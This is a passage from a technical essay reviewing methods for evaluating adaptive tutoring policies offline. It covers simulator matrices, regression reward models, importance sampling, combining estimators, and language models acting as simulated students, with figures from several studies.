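Two of the three simulators were BKT and deep knowledge tracing, as in the fractions case. The third was a dynamic key-value memory network, a neural network that keeps a separate estimate of the student's knowledge of each concept. This one used ten concepts.

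Each policy chose one question at a time. The random policy ignored the student's answers. The course-order policy moved to the next question after a right answer and repeated the question after a wrong one. The other three policies used BKT. "Mastery" picked the question the student was furthest from mastering, "likely correct" picked the one the student was most likely to get right, and "myopic" picked the one with the largest estimated benefit to the student's final result.

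The researchers fitted two reward models for each simulator to predict posttest scores. One was an ordinary linear regression, as in the original method. The other was a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients so that quirks of a small dataset affect the predictions less. The table gives the average predicted scores, as percentages, for 1,000 simulated students.

| | Random | Course order | Mastery | Likely correct | Myopic |
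|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, linear | 72.5 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 84.7 |
| Deep knowledge tracing, linear | 68.6 | 62.9 | 81.2 | 59.6 | 75.4 |
| Memory network, linear | 71.2 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| BKT, ridge | 78.9 | 77.3 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 93.4 |
| Deep knowledge tracing, ridge | 75.3 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Memory network, ridge | 73.3 | 74.6 | 73.9 | 75.4 | 75.2 |

The best policy depends on the simulator. The myopic policy does best under BKT and the mastery policy does best under deep knowledge tracing, whichever regression predicts the scores. Under the memory network, the mastery policy does best with the linear regression and the likely-correct policy does best with the ridge regression.

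Wang and colleagues object that nobody knows how many simulators are enough, since the next one might reverse a ranking that all the others support. They also argue that predictive accuracy doesn't show which simulator to trust. Deep knowledge tracing was the most accurate. Given one right and one wrong answer from the records, it assigned a higher probability of being correct to the right one about 78% of the time, compared with 77% for the memory network and 70% for BKT. Yet with the linear regression, it put the course order 5.7 points below random, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

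Later evidence supports them on accuracy. *RankCert* found only a weak rank correlation (0.14) between how well a kind of simulator predicted students' answers and how well it agreed on the ranking of tutoring policies.

### How much the reward model matters

The choice of regression had a surprisingly large effect. Under deep knowledge tracing, the gap between the best and worst policies is 21.6 points with the linear regression and 2.4 points with the ridge regression. The simulator and the policies are the same in both rows.

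The linear regression was probably at fault. Deep knowledge tracing describes a student's state with a long list of numbers, and 86 students are too few to estimate a separate coefficient for each number. On students left out of the fitting, the linear regression's typical error was 37 points, compared with 14 for the ridge regression. Real scores ranged from roughly 40% to 100%, so predicting 70% for every student would have been more accurate than the linear regression.

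Even under BKT, which has far fewer parameters to fit, the linear regression gave some strange predictions. Predicted scores for the myopic policy averaged 84.7, with a standard deviation of 35.9. If every score lay between 0 and 100, the highest possible standard deviation with that average would be 36.0, reached only if every student scored exactly 0 or 100. The regression must therefore have predicted scores above 100 for many simulated students.

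A reward model is trained on the states that real students reached, mostly by following the course order. A policy that keeps setting the hardest questions may produce states unlike any in the records, and a regression that works well for real students can be badly wrong on those states. So a matrix needs different reward models as well as different simulators.

### What the strict rule gives

The matrix does rank some of the policies in Wang and colleagues' results, although they claim it ranks none. The strict rule compares two policies at a time, and the myopic policy ranks above both random and the course order because it has a higher average in all six rows. With the ridge regression, mastery also ranks above random. Wang and colleagues describe the rule correctly, but in reading their results they look for a policy that is best or worst under every simulator, and there is none.

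Some of these margins are tiny. Under deep knowledge tracing with the ridge regression, myopic beats the course order by 0.14 points, or about one question on a 700-question test. The standard error from simulating 1,000 students under each policy is about 0.07 points, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain. Wang and colleagues treat very small differences as ties. If a policy must beat another by at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect, the only ranking left is myopic above random, and only with the ridge regression.

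The BKT rows are also a poor test of the myopic policy, because that policy uses BKT to choose questions. In the other four rows, its only large wins over random selection and the course order come from the linear regression with the 37-point error. The researchers also drew the number of questions per student from the old records regardless of the policy, so every row shares an assumption like the one that caused trouble in the first fractions experiment. The matrix's ranking here would be a weak reason to run a trial.

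There was no trial to show which simulator was right, so Wang and colleagues judged the results by their expectation that an expert's order would beat the random, mastery and likely-correct policies. That is reasonable, but experts can be wrong about which order is better. In Refraction, the designers' order did no better than random.

When the evidence is this thin, perhaps a cautious method should give no ranking. *RankCert* tested this idea in 1,280 artificial settings. One of five kinds of simulator stood in for real students, and the procedure used only the other four. In the subject area with the least agreement, two kinds of simulator picked the same best policy out of eight only 27% of the time. By sometimes naming no winner, the procedure lost less on average than a method that always picked one simulator's top policy.

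But the matrix did no better than a simpler method that used only one simulator and chose no policy when that simulator's result was uncertain. When the two methods did choose a policy, their choices were about equally good. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from not choosing when the results were uncertain, rather than from the extra simulators. This is discouraging for the matrix, although the "real" students in this test were simulated too.

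### Matching students to a policy after the fact

Wang and colleagues' alternative, MOCHI, checks whether each next question in a student's record was one that the policy would have recommended. If the policy recommends a ranked list, a match at position j counts for 1 / log₂(j + 1), so the top choice counts for 1 and the third for 0.5. Another version gives less weight to a match if students often went from the one question to the other anyway. The researchers average the matches for each student and correlate these averages with final scores. For the course order, the correlation with the posttest was 0.27 (p = 0.012). With one recommendation at a time, no other policy had a correlation above 0.06.

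Such a correlation can mislead because nobody assigned students to follow the order. Conscientious students may have followed it and also studied more at home. The correlation with the gain from pretest to posttest was only 0.08, which would make sense if the students who followed the order already knew more.

Part of the correlation also comes from the method itself. The course-order policy moves on only after a right answer, so a student who works straight down the list without repeating anything matches the policy exactly when they answer correctly. For this student, the measure of following the policy equals the proportion of right answers, which would predict the posttest score even if the order made no difference.

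There was little data to correlate for the adaptive policies. Students did what the myopic policy would have recommended only 0.8% of the time, or once or twice in a typical record of 168 answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MOCHI has difficulty with policies that students rarely happened to follow, and a prediction would be most useful for those policies.

### Brunskill's later method

Brunskill's later work with children also used recorded data, but from a program that had made its choices at random with known probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a story-based program that taught volume to children in grades 3 to 5. When a child wrote to the program's guide, a policy chose among a direct hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement and a smiley face. In the first study, the policy kept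 changing as it learned from the 269 children assigned to it.

The researchers then used these records to find a fixed policy for a second study. They compared 108 combinations of training method and settings. For each combination, they randomly split the children into two halves ten times, each time deriving a policy from one half and estimating its result on the other. They chose the combination with the highest average estimate. Like the matrix, this procedure separates what produces a policy from what tests it, but it uses different children rather than different student models.

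They used weighted importance sampling for the estimates, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of students. In the earlier example, where only one student matched and scored 8, this gives an estimate of 8 instead of about 17,000. That is a possible score, but it is still based on one student.

The winning policy imitated the average behaviour of the changing policy in the first study. This made it easier to evaluate, because its choices resembled those in the records and no child's records needed a very large weight. The imitation also limited how much the new policy could improve on the old one.

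The second study had 35 children from a more varied population. The 17 with the guide gained an average of 0.70 points out of 8, while the 18 in the control group lost 0.22, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). Given the spread of the scores, the guide's true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about half a point to a gain of 2.3 points, relative to the control group. The seven children with the guide who had started with the lowest scores gained 2.29 points. They did significantly better than similar children in the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The control program had neither a story nor any hints, so the study couldn't show whether the policy's choices caused the difference between the groups.

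Ruan and colleagues had earlier used a simulator to choose settings such as network size, but they did not use a matrix of simulators to choose the final policy.

### Combining several estimates

Brunskill has also worked on what to do when different methods of offline evaluation disagree. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *OPERA*, combine the estimates V₁ to Vₖ into a weighted sum:

V = α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + … + αₖVₖ

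where the weights add up to 1 and minimise the expected squared error. If two estimates are unbiased and have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either.

In practice the errors are unknown because nobody knows the policy's true value. The method therefore recalculates each estimate on many random samples of the data and measures how far the results fall from the estimate on the full dataset. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with 200 patients, the combined estimate had a mean squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.24 for the best single method. In one robot-control task, its typical error was 13.0, compared with 60.7 for a plain average of the same estimates.

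A constant error hardly shows up in this calculation, because a method that is wrong by the same amount on every sample still gives similar results and so looks accurate. In Nie and colleagues' own check on the sepsis task, resampling underestimated the true error in all four cases. For one method, it estimated an error of 0.016 when the true error was 0.098.

This matters for simulators because, in the second fractions trial, resampling the records would have repeated the same wrong assumption about time in every sample, so no weights chosen that way would have corrected the prediction. Nie and colleagues also warn that combining estimates can achieve little if all of them are unreliable. A matrix at least shows the results separately, so a researcher can see when they disagree.

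### Learning a policy from the records

*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data*, from June 2026, places student proficiency and problem difficulty on a single scale and learns how difficult a problem to give each student. A right answer gives a reward equal to the problem's difficulty, measured from the easiest problem, and a wrong answer gives zero. A good policy therefore sets the hardest problems that students can still solve reasonably often.

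The researchers used four datasets, each with between about 4,000 and 100,000 students. They derived policies from 80% of the students and used five estimation methods to test them on the other 20%. On three datasets, the best policy's estimated reward was 22.5% to 38.9% higher than the existing policy's in the tutor. On the fourth, the gain was about 7%.

That fourth dataset also gives a clear example of a model overestimating the policy chosen with it. The researchers' model of proficiency and difficulty estimated that its best policy would earn about 21% more than the existing policy, while reweighting the recorded results suggested it would earn about 16% less. Comparing several estimates exposed the problem, as a matrix can. But all five methods used the same reward, which measures success on difficult problems rather than how much students learn, and no students have yet tried the policies.

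The evidence from real students is better for policies that treat each choice separately. In 2023, Schmucker and colleagues tested their policies for choosing what help to give after a wrong answer, using over 166,000 practice sessions across six science courses. In every course, students were more likely to get the question right on their next attempt than when the help was chosen at random, with improvements of 5.2% to 15.0%. However, random help is a weak baseline, and these policies never had to choose a sequence of problems.

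### Language models as simulated students

Language models have made possible a new kind of simulator that can reply in words to a tutor's explanations. The simplest approach is to ask a general model to act like a student. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested how realistic this is, using about 1,900 real online conversations between maths tutors and middle-school students. At each point in a conversation, they had a model write the student's next message and compared it with the real one.

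With simple instructions, GPT-4.1 produced the same kind of message as the real student, such as an answer or a request for help, 50% of the time. When the student made a mistake, it made the same mistake only 2% of the time. A much smaller model trained on real conversations matched the kind of message 68% of the time and the mistake 5% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was given a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation, it still reproduced just 19% of the mistakes.

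GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a more capable model is not necessarily better at simulating a student, because it has to make the mistakes a learner would. In *HACHIMI-II* (October 2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues still described role-played students as performing at the level of the underlying model and seldom making real learners' errors. A matrix with several role-played students could therefore have the same flaw in every row.

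Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, instead trained a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners of chess, English writing or maths. They trained a small language model first on records from many learners, then on one learner's own records. The chess simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for a specialised model of human play. In maths, the advantage over GPT-5.4 was small, at 64% against 61%.

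The researchers also measured how often a simulator corrected a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. In chess, the new simulators did so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. But this measure compares the simulator's response with the correct answer, not with what the real learner did after the same guidance. A simulated student who understood every explanation at once would get a perfect score, even though it would make almost any teaching policy look effective.

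Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. Expert players judged 90.5% of its responses free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% for the same tutor before this training and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The highest-scoring tutor's training also included a separate penalty for misdescribing the board, which may explain much of the improvement in accuracy. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether chess players learned more from its explanations.

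Neither Scarlatos and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues checked a teaching policy against several simulators. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *PEARL*. They tested a maths tutor with three student simulators, and with all three it did better than the model they started from. In their main comparison, though, the score was another language model's rating of the conversation.

Such ratings have the same problem as the reward models in the Java test. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) compared five tutors on simulated students with five states of engagement. The tutors ranked in the same order in 10-turn and 20-turn conversations. When a different language model rated a set of 200 conversations, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.80, equivalent to two pairs of neighbouring tutors swapping places.
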